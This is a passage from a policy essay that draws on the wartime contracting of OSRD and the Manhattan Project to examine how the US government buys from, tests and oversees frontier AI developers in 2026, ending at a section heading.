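# Lessons from wartime research contracting for state partnerships with frontier AI developers

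## Wartime research contracts and today's government dealings with AI developers

During the Second World War, the United States government bought scientific research from universities and private companies on a larger scale than ever before. The main civilian buyer was the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which signed contracts for work on radar, rockets, explosives, penicillin and, until 1943, atomic fission. The Army and Navy bought the finished weapons, and the Army's Manhattan District built the atomic bomb. Most of the scientists worked for the contractors, not the state, so the two sides had to settle by contract much of what an employer settles by giving orders: who chose the problems, who owned the inventions, who could read the results, and who paid if something went wrong.

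Politicians and scholars have since held up the wartime effort, usually meaning the Manhattan Project, as a template for other problems such as clean energy and COVID-19. Gross and Sampat (2022) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD is often the better comparison, since it ran dozens of programmes and started the atomic one. The comparison is now relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The US government already buys from these companies, tests some of their models before release, and asks them for safety commitments.

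### How NDRC became OSRD

In June 1940 France was falling to the German army, and a small group of American science administrators expected their country to be drawn into the war without the weapons it would need. Their leader, Vannevar Bush, was an engineer and former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who now headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. The group also included Karl Compton, president of MIT, James Conant, president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. On 12 June Bush took President Roosevelt a proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Roosevelt approved it, and the committee was formally established on 27 June with Bush as chairman.

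The National Defense Research Committee had eight members: the four founders, the physicist Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the Commissioner of Patents, Conway Coe, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. No law specifically established it, and it was formally a committee of the Council of National Defense, a dormant body of cabinet secretaries dating from 1916. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, describes this arrangement as a quick way to give Bush's group the power to sign contracts and easy access to the President's funds.

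At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) decided to contract research out rather than build government laboratories. This was a radical step because, outside agriculture, the federal government had paid for very little research beyond its own laboratories. Earlier plans to do so had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy, while the government had to account to taxpayers for how their money was spent. With war close, the NDRC went ahead anyway and placed over 200 contracts in its first year.

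The first year also exposed gaps. NDRC could show that a new device worked, but it had little means of developing one for factory production. It had no medical programme, although disease had killed more servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier American war. It also coordinated poorly with researchers elsewhere in the government. Roosevelt responded with Executive Order 8807 of 28 June 1941, which created OSRD inside the Executive Office of the President. Bush became its director, reporting directly to Roosevelt, and Congress now appropriated the money. NDRC remained as the weapons-research arm, under Conant, alongside a new Committee on Medical Research under the pharmacologist A. N. Richards.

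Under the order, both committees could only advise. A weapons project usually began lower down, in a specialist section where civilian scientists met officers who knew the problem in the field. The section drafted a plan naming possible contractors and the likely cost and duration. The committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision, though urgent requests could go straight to him. Medical projects instead began with proposals from laboratories, which outside panels of medical researchers graded.

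OSRD stayed fairly small for what it did. At its peak it had 850 full-time paid employees and about 1,500 people in all, and civilian scientists led it at every level. Owens contrasts it with the War Industries Board of the First World War, which also relied on private elites but had little more than advisory power. OSRD could commit public money, and NDRC had started a year and a half before the United States entered the war. Bush's access to the President also helped when other agencies resisted. The Naval Research Laboratory, for instance, saw NDRC as a competitor, and Bush got around it by winning over other Navy offices.

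Much of the evidence about OSRD comes from people who took part, above all Irvin Stewart, who administered the contracts, and James Phinney Baxter, the agency's official historian. Gross and Sampat rely on both, but warn that such authors may have been promoting their own policy aims when they recorded OSRD's achievements.

### Research contracts, weapons orders and the Manhattan District

OSRD contracted for research rather than weapons, so it could not buy the way an army orders trucks, by writing a specification, inviting bids and paying on delivery. In a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, which Owens quotes, Bush pointed out that neither side knows at the outset what the researchers will find, how they will find it or what the search will cost. A research contract therefore had no specifications and no competitive bidding. The contractor met its obligation by applying its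 skill to the problem and reporting the results, and it was paid whether or not it found a solution.

Radar shows how this fitted together with military buying. In the autumn of 1940, a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. The device generates the microwaves that a compact and precise radar set needs. NDRC founded a laboratory at MIT to exploit it and chose the name Radiation Laboratory to mislead. About 20 scientists started work on 10 November 1940, several months before the contract was finished, and the staff later grew to about 4,000.

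OSRD's radar contracts came to $156.9 million. By 1945 the armed services had bought over $3 billion worth of radar and another $300 million of equipment for jamming it, so they spent roughly twenty dollars on hardware for every dollar OSRD put into research. Firms such as General Electric and Western Electric did the large-scale manufacturing, but research and production overlapped. The MIT laboratory built small emergency batches for the Army, and manufacturers sent engineers there to learn each device before setting up a production line.

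The bomb began as an OSRD programme too. NDRC absorbed an existing government committee on uranium in 1940, but NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission deserved wartime funding. In October 1941 Bush put the matter to Roosevelt, who told him to proceed. By May 1942 researchers were pursuing five rival methods of making bomb material, and the programme's leaders wanted to start building pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved that any of them would work at scale. Bush and Conant sent the plan to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army build the plants.

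OSRD signed over 100 fission contracts, worth $19 million in total, with nearly 50 contractors. On 1 May 1943 it transferred the work to the Army Corps of Engineers, whose Manhattan District, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves, turned the research groups into an engineering and production organisation. Owens dates the transfer to the end of 1942. The Army had started work on the plants while OSRD was still running the research, so the two dates may mark different stages of the same handover. Bush, Conant and Tolman stayed on as advisers and watched the first test explosion in July 1945.

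After the handover, a general ran the fission work, which had a single product to deliver. OSRD continued to run a broad portfolio under civilian leadership for many military users. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for a new technology are therefore asking for something quite different from an OSRD, particularly in who leads it.

### Where the money went

OSRD had spent over $536 million by mid-1946, which Gross and Sampat put at more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. Its budget rose from $6.2 million in the first year, 1940–41, to $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third, which leaves roughly $350 million for the last three years together.

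Counts of OSRD contracts differ. Gross and Sampat give a total of over 2,500, but the categories they list (1,500 from NDRC, 570 from the Committee on Medical Research and roughly 100 for fission) add up to only about 2,170. The other 330 or more contracts fall outside these categories. Other published figures of around 2,200 probably come from a similar sum.

A few institutions received most of the money. Ten universities received 61.5 per cent of the total and ten firms another 12.5 per cent; MIT and Caltech alone received nearly 40 per cent. Three states, Massachusetts, California and New York, accounted for almost three quarters of NDRC's contracts by value. NDRC's leaders foresaw complaints about this concentration and accepted the risk. They wanted results fast, so they favoured contractors that needed the fewest new people, buildings and instruments to begin. The table gives the sums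 that Gross and Sampat compiled from the agency's records for the contractors most relevant here.

| Contractor | OSRD contracts (share of total) | Main war work |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million (23.1%) | Ran the Radiation Laboratory, the centre of radar research |
| Caltech | $76.6 million (16.6%) | Developed rockets and guided missiles |
| Columbia University | $27.1 million (5.9%) | Worked on submarine detection and on separating uranium for the bomb |
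| Western Electric, with Bell Laboratories | $15.2 million (3.3%), Western Electric only | Developed radar with MIT and manufactured it |
| University of Chicago | $5.7 million (1.2%) | Did the research behind plutonium production at its Metallurgical Laboratory |
| du Pont | $5.4 million (1.2%) | Built and ran plutonium plants for the Manhattan District |

The figures for Chicago and du Pont badly understate their wartime work because they leave out contracts with the Army. The two jobs were closely linked. On 2 December 1942 the Chicago group produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Its experimental pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so producing plutonium fast enough took an industrial company.

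By most accounts the system worked. OSRD's contractors produced nearly 8,000 inventions and more than 10,000 technical reports, and several of their devices changed the course of the fighting. Bush managed research from Washington and left private contractors to carry it out. Owens does not dispute that this let him mobilise quickly, but argues that it also encouraged public-private arrangements to multiply with nobody in control of them. The civilian oversight Bush had hoped for after the war failed, and Owens traces the failure to the contracting method itself. His argument is compatible with Gross and Sampat's favourable verdict, which concerns how well the research went rather than who could govern it afterwards.

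### What the US government now buys, receives and asks for

No single agency like OSRD handles the government's dealings with frontier AI developers. As a customer, the Department of Defense signed contracts in the summer of 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes, which became the basis of tools now on its classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, after a falling-out with Anthropic, the department was preparing in September 2026 to stop using the company's models for classified work.

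Testing before release depends on the companies' consent. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials ask developers for access to models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability, for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets that threshold and applies it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research.

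On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

In science, companies are contributing resources to the government. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven partners have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission Consortium, including $200 million from OpenAI.

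Public ownership of AI developers has so far only been proposed. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds a 5 per cent stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

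Other governments deal with the same companies. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, with about eight times the budget of the American centre.

### What safety oversight means

Safety oversight is the ability of people outside a project's management to learn of hazards, test claims that the work is safe, and delay or stop it. A government can be deeply involved in a project without overseeing its safety, because an official who directs the work is part of the project's management.

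Outside experts do not by themselves provide safety oversight, either. Before Roosevelt's decision of October 1941, NDRC asked a committee of physicists who were not deeply involved in fission research to review the uranium programme. The reviewers could scrutinise the researchers' claims, but NDRC had asked them whether fission held military promise and deserved priority, and they recommended a "strongly intensified effort". Nobody had asked them whether the research was dangerous or given them the power to halt it.

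An arrangement can also provide one of these abilities without another. Under Executive Order 14409, government testers may get a month with a model and learn that it is very good at breaking into computer networks. They cannot use the order to hold back its release, because the order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Under the September accord, an outside auditor tests a company's controls, but a committee of the company's own board evaluates the findings, and people inside the company decide what to do about a bad report.

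The power to delay is probably the hardest of the three abilities to get into a contract, because governments tend to enter these partnerships to go faster. Stewart recalled that the need for speed "hung like a sword" over NDRC when it chose contractors. Accepting an overseer with the power to stop work would have meant giving up speed, which the committee cared about most.

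## Checking whether the wartime precedent fits frontier AI

In 1940 and 1941, NDRC asked leading American companies to take their best researchers off company work and lend them to the government at cost. Many agreed, partly because they expected the country to fight. In peacetime, companies offered the same terms might all refuse. Many of OSRD's arrangements depended on circumstances outside the contract, so a drafter has to check which of these still hold before copying them.

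A wartime precedent has to fit AI more closely to serve as a model than to serve as a warning. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike. In one of these works, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He warns against putting off AI safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system, because rivals will probably be close behind by then. Most of the differences between AI and uranium do not weaken that warning, but they do weaken the case for running AI development the way the Army ran the bomb project.

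### Proposals that borrow from the war

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations, and the commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) quotes a passage in which the commission also called for the executive branch to have multiyear authority and funds to contract with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. This contracting sounds more like OSRD than the general in charge of secret laboratories that the name "Manhattan Project" suggests.

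In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham draws on three models instead of the Manhattan Project: the War Production Board, which converted American industry to war work; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers that the Pentagon half funded from the late 1980s. He proposes a National AGI Consortium with a private-sector majority on its board. It would coordinate energy and computing and pay for research that no single firm has enough reason to fund, such as evaluation standards. Congress would have to renew it every five years.

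The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws yet another lesson, the importance of talent and steady research funding. People who cite the same war may therefore want an army-run project, a set of contracts, an industrial consortium or a bigger science budget, and each depends on different conditions.

| Condition | United States, 1940–45 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
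|---|---|---|
| Money | Federal government | Mostly private companies and their investors |
| Customer | Armed services and Allied governments | Consumers, businesses and governments |
| Expertise | Universities and industrial laboratories, whose scientists also ran OSRD | Mostly the developers themselves |
| Sale to the public | Rare during the war, with penicillin an exception | Routine |
| Copying | Required factories and, for the bomb, scarce material | Requires the model weights and chips to run them |
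| War | Declared in December 1941 | Rivalry with China, without a declared war |
| Source of danger | Explosives, poisons and radiation at work; weapons in use | Misuse by customers; models that act against their developers' intentions |

### Money and customers

The gap in funding is enormous. In July 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make $735–750 billion of capital investments that year, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Some of this has nothing to do with AI. A forecast in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share at about 75 per cent for these four companies plus Oracle, which would make it around $550 billion here. (Google and Meta train frontier models of their own, while Amazon and Microsoft also build capacity that other developers rent.)

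The four companies now spend about as much on AI every week as OSRD spent in its whole existence (just over $9 billion in 2022 prices). *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that OSRD's spending peaked at $167.5 million in the year ending June 1945. That is roughly $2.8 billion in 2022 prices, or about half of one per cent of the companies' 2026 figure.

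These ratios exaggerate the difference, because OSRD paid for research while the companies are mainly buying chips and buildings. A fairer wartime total would include hardware, such as the $3.3 billion that the armed services spent on radar and jamming equipment. That comes to about $55 billion at the same conversion rate, which is still only a tenth of one year's AI investment. AI investment is also larger relative to the economy. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of national output in its peak year, while $550 billion is well over 1 per cent of America's today.

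In 1940 no one else was offering research money on OSRD's scale. Gross and Sampat estimate that its total spending was ten to a hundred times what the federal government had been investing in research. This gave OSRD strong bargaining power, although several companies still refused its first patent terms. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025 are worth at most $800 million together, and a developer that dislikes the safety conditions in such a contract can afford to lose it. A government that wants inspectors inside these companies will probably need to pass legislation or offer something the companies cannot easily buy. Electricity is one candidate, since Pham notes that data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

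Private money also makes stopping more expensive. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that this is what separates AI from the bomb. Winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas much of today's market depends on continued AI investment. Tooze does not estimate how bad such a crash would be, and a short delay to one model is much less drastic than ending the boom. Still, General Groves never had to deal with shareholders, while an official considering a delay in 2026 has to expect resistance from them and from lenders, as well as from the project's managers.

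The wartime customer was also easier to serve, because the officers who helped OSRD choose its problems belonged to the forces that would buy the results. Gross and Sampat regard private customers as one of the main limits on applying the OSRD model to climate change or COVID-19, because firms and households can choose whether to adopt a technology. This limit applies at least as strongly to AI.

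### Expertise, copying and public release

By October 1941 OSRD's research already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, by Stewart's count from a standard directory of scientists. Loose contracts were workable because these scientists' colleagues ran the agency, so a section chief who read a contractor's report could usually judge whether it was any good.

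The small American centre that tests AI models is in a much weaker position than OSRD was. If officials copied OSRD's loose terms without its in-house expertise, they would have to take the developers' word for most things. But OSRD's expertise came with a conflict of interest. Its experts largely came from the institutions it paid, and the presidents of MIT and Harvard sat on the committee that voted on contracts. Hiring AI company staff to oversee AI companies would provide the needed expertise but create the same conflict.

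Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the government faces a concentration of ability more like that of wartime radar than of modern medicine. Gross and Sampat caution that research capacity in the United States is now far more dispersed than in 1940, with thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 active research universities, but that change matters less for frontier AI.

Public release is harder to fit into the precedent. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts that the nuclear comparison is useful for highlighting the power of single individuals, since the heads of AI companies decide on releases much as a president alone can order a nuclear launch. But a warhead does its damage directly, whereas the harm from an AI model may come later, when a malicious customer uses it to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Gibbons cites two other analysts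 who find no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a general-purpose capability that can be improved.

Frontier AI models are released to the public, which is a good reason not to treat AI as a bomb. It is a weaker reason to reject the Office of Scientific Research and Development as a precedent, because the office also worked on medicines that reached the public. American penicillin output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, and civilians got some of it. But no radar or fission contractor could decide during the war to put its device on general sale. A drafter who wants the government to have a say over the release of AI models therefore has no wartime clause to copy and will have to write a new one.

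The timing of that clause is critical because models can be copied, and the power to stop a project achieves very little after the model's weights are released. Spies carried the bomb's design to Moscow, but the Soviet Union still had to build plants to produce the fissile material. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, already has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Several works in Hatz's review suggest controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium, but they concede that chips are harder to detect and that people can use released weights to get around hardware controls.

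### War and danger

The absence of a declared war is a smaller difference than it seems, because NDRC set its basic contract terms before the United States entered the war. The important condition was a widely shared expectation of war. Once the fighting began, the country drafted more than 10 million men, and Gross and Sampat think the danger to friends and relatives helps explain why scientists signed up so readily and worked so hard.

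Officials now try to create similar urgency with words. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 refers to "the AI arms race", and Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, complains that the memo assumes the race exists instead of arguing that it does. Most scholars in Hatz's review see an arms race in military applications of AI, but not in AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy.

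Scientists and companies put up with secrecy and government direction during the war partly because they expected both to stop when the fighting did, and OSRD did close. Rivalry with China has no comparable endpoint, so emergency terms in an AI contract could last indefinitely unless they had an expiry date.

In terms of danger, AI today is more like the bomb in 1942 than in 1946. OSRD and the Army signed their fission contracts before anyone had seen an atomic explosion, so their drafters also had to provide for a largely theoretical hazard. Critics of the nuclear analogy often observe, correctly, that the world agreed about the bomb's danger after Hiroshima and has reached no such agreement about AI, but these contracts were signed before that agreement existed.

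The people building AI may also have motives similar to those of the people who built the atomic bomb. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examined the reasons the bomb's makers gave for continuing, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history, and found them "eerily similar" to arguments from AI developers. One book is a narrow basis for a claim about motives. But if he is right, a contractor's sincere worry about the danger does not replace oversight by an outsider with the power to intervene.

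### Which wartime model comes closest

Gross and Sampat cite Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme of 2020, as a recent example of a government choosing the narrower model. The programme took inspiration from the Manhattan Project and produced vaccines quickly. But there was no equivalent for treatments, diagnostic tests, contact tracing or safety in schools, and no body like OSRD to notice the gaps and commission the missing research. Gross and Sampat concede that political divisions would have made an OSRD harder to run.

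They were writing about pandemics and climate change, but extending the argument to AI seems reasonable. A programme "dedicated to racing to" AGI, as the commission put it, would have one target, and research on testing and containing the system would compete with that target for people and chips. An agency with a broad portfolio could fund such research as a separate goal.

The arsenal proposal is strongest on infrastructure. The War Production Board dealt with firms that already knew how to make things but needed materials, plants and guaranteed orders. AI companies likewise need power lines and permits that only governments can provide. The proposal is much weaker on oversight. Hamiltonian Journal cites the independent audits in SEMATECH's charter as a safeguard, but those auditors checked how the consortium spent public money, and a financial audit can approve all the spending on a dangerous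 experiment. A board on which member companies hold the majority is part of the project's management, so it can't provide independent oversight either.

Some AI governance researchers doubt that Washington will choose any single model. They predict "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control piece by piece through reporting duties, officials stationed inside companies, board seats, and approval of large training runs. Outright ownership would be a last resort, because seizing parts of companies worth trillions of dollars would be very hard legally and politically. They present this as a forecast and do not recommend it.

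Events up to late 2026 fit the forecast fairly well, though so far the government has mostly made requests, which the companies have mostly accepted. The history of fission is a reason not to count on gradual change, because that programme went from a committee's research budget to Army control in about three years, once its leaders believed a bomb was feasible. Whatever the pace, an official stationed in a laboratory to keep its models away from China may have no authority over whether those models are safe.

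In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects government ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". He argues that they all replace market competition with political decisions, because officials end up choosing which firms, techniques and applications to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

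OSRD is a partial counterexample to Thierer's argument, since its officials chose firms and techniques with some success. But they had a military customer to tell them what it needed, and they hedged by paying for rival approaches. Officials steering a consumer industry would have no such customer, so Thierer's argument is strong against government direction of commercial AI. It is weaker against safety tests, which could take the form of a general rule. The government already buys AI systems, so it has to write contracts for them whatever it thinks of nationalisation.

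The precedent fits best where the government is the customer for the research itself. If an agency paid universities and companies to develop ways to test models, secure their weights or detect deception, it would be the main funder and a main user of the results, which would mostly not yet be on the market. OSRD's methods could apply to that work with few changes. They fit badly where the aim is to control a product that a company has financed itself and already sells to the public.

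### How far to trust the record

Bush is the clearest case of a participant whose account may have served his own policy aims. Late in the war, Roosevelt wrote to ask him what lessons OSRD held for peacetime. Gross and Sampat report that Bush and other advisers had drafted the letter themselves to counter Senator Kilgore's plans for government science funding. Bush's answer, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, warned against carrying wartime methods into peace, which suited his opposition to government management of civilian research. Elsewhere, though, he called OSRD's administration a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings". Anyone can quote Bush for or against copying OSRD, so his opinion should not carry much weight.

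Contract clauses and payment records show what the parties agreed and what it cost, whatever anyone wanted to prove later. Explanations of why something worked are less dependable and need more care. Stewart, for instance, had administered the flexible contracts that he credited with giving researchers freedom to use their judgement.

The fame of the successful projects also distorts the picture. Many books cover radar and the bomb, but few people outside the history of medicine know that OSRD also tried to make penicillin synthetically. Some of the scientists promised results within months, but they ran into unexpected chemical difficulties, the British and American teams shared too little information, and the programme closed once fermentation was producing enough of the drug. The programme may even have done harm, because manufacturers reportedly hesitated to build fermentation plants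 that a synthetic process could make obsolete. The research did later help chemists develop useful semi-synthetic penicillins. The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but its main discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war. The troops took atabrine, which was already on sale before the war.

Both programmes used the same agency and much the same methods as the successes. A history that left them out would make OSRD's contracts look more reliable than they were.

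The hardest problem is that there was only one such war, so nobody can observe what different contracts would have produced. Hatz notes that scholars of the nuclear precedent face the same difficulty. Historians can partly get around it by comparing OSRD programmes with one another, because their terms varied. But officials chose the terms to suit the project. For example, they tended to keep patent rights where the government had paid for a new laboratory, so a difference in results between two programmes may come from the laboratory rather than the patent clause.

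## Choosing who directs the work and how it is paid for

A government that wants research done can hire scientists for its own laboratories, pay outside organisations, or take over a project that others have started. In 1940 the Army and Navy both had laboratories, but rearmament was about to swamp them with routine testing. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968) reports that General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, was pleased to let the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) take over some Army research and willing to transfer money for it.

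NDRC contracted the work out partly because the people it needed already worked elsewhere. Few leading scientists took government jobs in peacetime, since universities and companies offered better pay and more freedom. Under a contract they could stay in their laboratories and start at once. The committee went to universities first because it expected weapons orders to overload American industry. A government that copied NDRC today would have to start with the AI companies, which employ most of the relevant experts and control the computers.

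### A sponsor separate from the users

Bush wanted NDRC to be outside both the Army and the Navy. In January 1945, in testimony to Congress that Baxter quotes, he argued that "research and procurement are incompatible". An office that buys weapons has to get large numbers of standard items to the troops on time, and new inventions upset its schedules. If the same office also runs research, its officers tend to overrate their own devices and to be slow to adopt anyone else's.

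Bush's favourite example was the proximity fuze, a radio set that fitted inside an artillery shell and detonated it near its target. In a 1968 foreword to Baxter's book, he admitted that the idea looked absurd at first and argued that it would never have got through conventional channels. Baxter adds that German research in the early war years took place mostly in military and industrial laboratories that concentrated on improving existing weapons. Hitler's orders halted basic research on radar from 1940 to 1942.

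These comparisons are only suggestive. Germany also expected a short war and drafted thousands of its scientists, so the position of research in the hierarchy is only one possible explanation. American service laboratories could innovate too, and the Naval Research Laboratory did much of the early work on radar before NDRC existed. Bush also had a stake in the question, because he was testifying about how to organise military research after the war and wanted civilians to keep a strong role. But officials at the Bureau of the Budget, who had less at stake, agreed with him. According to *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, they wrote in August 1944 that OSRD owed its success largely to its "independent status".

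OSRD's independence had drawbacks. The agency could not make the services accept its help, and the Army's Ordnance Department wanted very little help with tanks. Few people were in a position to check Bush, either. Roosevelt approved the original proposal in ten minutes, according to Carnegie Science, and did not interfere afterwards. Bush later recalled protests that the whole thing was "an end run" by a small group of scientists and engineers to get authority and money.

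His argument for separating research from buying applies at least as well to safety testing. The Pentagon has built tools on frontier models, and its officials would have to replace those tools if the models proved unreliable. Testers who don't report to those officials lack that reason to overlook problems. But OSRD's independence protected people who wanted to build things quickly. An independent AI agency with the same mission could skip safety checks with just as little interference, so its founders would have to require those checks in its mandate.

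### Four ways to organise the work

The choice of sponsor left open who would run the work from day to day. The wartime government used four main arrangements, which differed greatly in how likely outsiders were to see what was going on.

| Arrangement | Wartime example | Who ran the daily work | What an outside official could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract with a firm | Radar work at Western Electric and Bell Laboratories | The firm's own managers | Read reports and decline to renew |
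| University laboratory built for the purpose | Radiation Laboratory at MIT | A director and steering committee, mostly from other universities | Visit, redirect the programme or move part of it elsewhere |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | Plutonium works at Hanford, Washington | Managers from du Pont, to the Army's requirements | Inspect on the owner's behalf and replace the operator |
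| Army command | Fission research after May 1943 | Contractors' scientists under General Groves | Very little without Army clearance |

Firms under research contracts often worked on problems close to their normal business. It could be hard to separate the government's project from the company's own, which is one reason the two sides fought over patents. A contract to evaluate a frontier model would raise the same difficulty, because the developer would be testing something it was also preparing to sell.

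Some firms did not need the government's money. Gross and Sampat describe how OSRD's Committee on Medical Research gave token contracts, with no funding, to companies that were already trying to synthesise penicillin, mainly to help them share information and license inventions. Companies producing natural penicillin also paid for their own research. The government helped them get scarce equipment and waivers from antitrust scrutiny, and they agreed to let the committee organise the clinical trials. Hospitals received the drug free and sent back detailed case reports, eventually on more than 10,000 patients.

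The penicillin trials are probably the closest wartime parallel to independent testing of a privately financed AI model. However, AI developers lack the reasons drug companies had for agreeing to the trials. Penicillin was at first too scarce to sell widely, and good results would persuade the military to buy it. An AI company can sell its model to millions of people immediately, so it gives up much more by waiting for outside tests.

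NDRC had hoped to leave most scientists at their home institutions, but radar research needed airfields and many specialists in one place. It chose MIT for the Radiation Laboratory because the university had a few microwave experts, could attract others, and was close to the ocean and Boston's airport. MIT managed the laboratory but did not dominate it. The director, Lee DuBridge, came from the University of Rochester, and by the end of the war only one MIT professor sat on the steering committee. In 1945 the staff included people from 69 academic institutions. An AI laboratory could likewise borrow researchers from several companies and universities, so that the government would not depend on a single developer for its knowledge.

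After Pearl Harbor the Radiation Laboratory also set up a group to jam enemy radar, under Frederick Terman of Stanford. OSRD soon moved the group to Harvard and gave it a separate contract because its aims, culture and security needs were different. Researchers whose job is to make AI models misbehave could also benefit from having their own budget and managers. The parallel is loose, though, because Terman's group was trying to defeat German and Japanese radar, not test MIT's.

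At a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the government owns the site and a company runs it. Du Pont ran the Hanford plant this way during the war, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. As owner, the government can send in inspectors without negotiating for access, and it can replace the operator without losing the plant. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories still work this way. But ownership does not give anyone a motive for caution, and at Hanford the Army was both the owner and the party in a hurry.

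When the Army took over fission research in May 1943, scientists in Chicago still worked for a university, but the university now answered to General Groves. Baxter reports that only three people (Bush, Conant and Tolman) at OSRD, the civilian agency that had started the programme, kept their clearance for the project. The agency understood the science but lost almost all ability to question the programme. Civilian AI testers could likewise lose access if a military or intelligence agency took over a frontier project, unless a law or contract already guaranteed it.

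### From proposal to work

NDRC's procedure was quick because few people had to agree. A project could go from its section to a committee vote and then to Bush for approval within a week. Either Bush or Irvin Stewart could then act as contracting officer. Baxter thought that collecting the necessary approvals in a large department might have taken a fortnight. The full contract took much longer to draw up, so OSRD sent a letter of intent, and the contractor usually started work weeks or months before signing the contract.

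A small project at Caltech shows how far a contract could lag behind the work. At a meeting in October 1940, the chemist Linus Pauling learned that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure oxygen in airmen's breathing equipment. Within days he thought of using magnetism, because oxygen responds to a magnet much more strongly than other common gases. The first version was a success. In June 1941 he wrote to NDRC about further work, apparently on a version for the Navy's rebreathers, and on 25 July Bush authorised him to proceed, promising a formal contract for $4,250 as soon as possible. On 17 February 1942, Pauling (1942) told Stewart that the work was three-quarters complete and the contract had still not arrived.

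This hardly mattered for an oxygen meter, but it could matter a great deal on a hazardous project, because a sponsor still negotiating safety conditions when the work is three-quarters complete can hold up only the last quarter. Anyone who uses a letter contract to start AI development quickly should therefore put the safety conditions in the letter.

The full contract left most of the research to the contractor's judgement. According to Stewart, under the performance clause the contractor agreed to investigate a given problem and deliver a final report by a set date. The clause stated the objective in general terms and did not prescribe a method. Some contractors also had to supply hardware. Pauling, for example, promised one working instrument. He asked for $4,250 with no fixed division between salaries, wages and supplies.

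The freedom to choose methods suited research whose outcome nobody could predict. In his 1945 letter to Senator Kilgore, Bush argued that a research contract cannot restrict methods at all. That would be a bad rule for AI, because a developer could give an untested model access to the open internet and still meet its objective and file an excellent report. A contract can leave the scientific approach to the developer but prohibit a few dangerous procedures or require approval for them.

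OSRD also kept its commitments short. Contracts often ran for six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. At each renewal, OSRD could stop paying without proving that the contractor had broken the terms. OSRD used renewals to judge progress, but a government could also make renewal of an AI developer's contract depend on safety tests by people outside the project.

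A renewal date gives the state more leverage over a laboratory that depends on the contract for funding than over a company with private investors, which can decline the renewal and continue its work. The date also has to come before the dangerous step, so a review after six months is too late if the developer trains and releases the model in five.

### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

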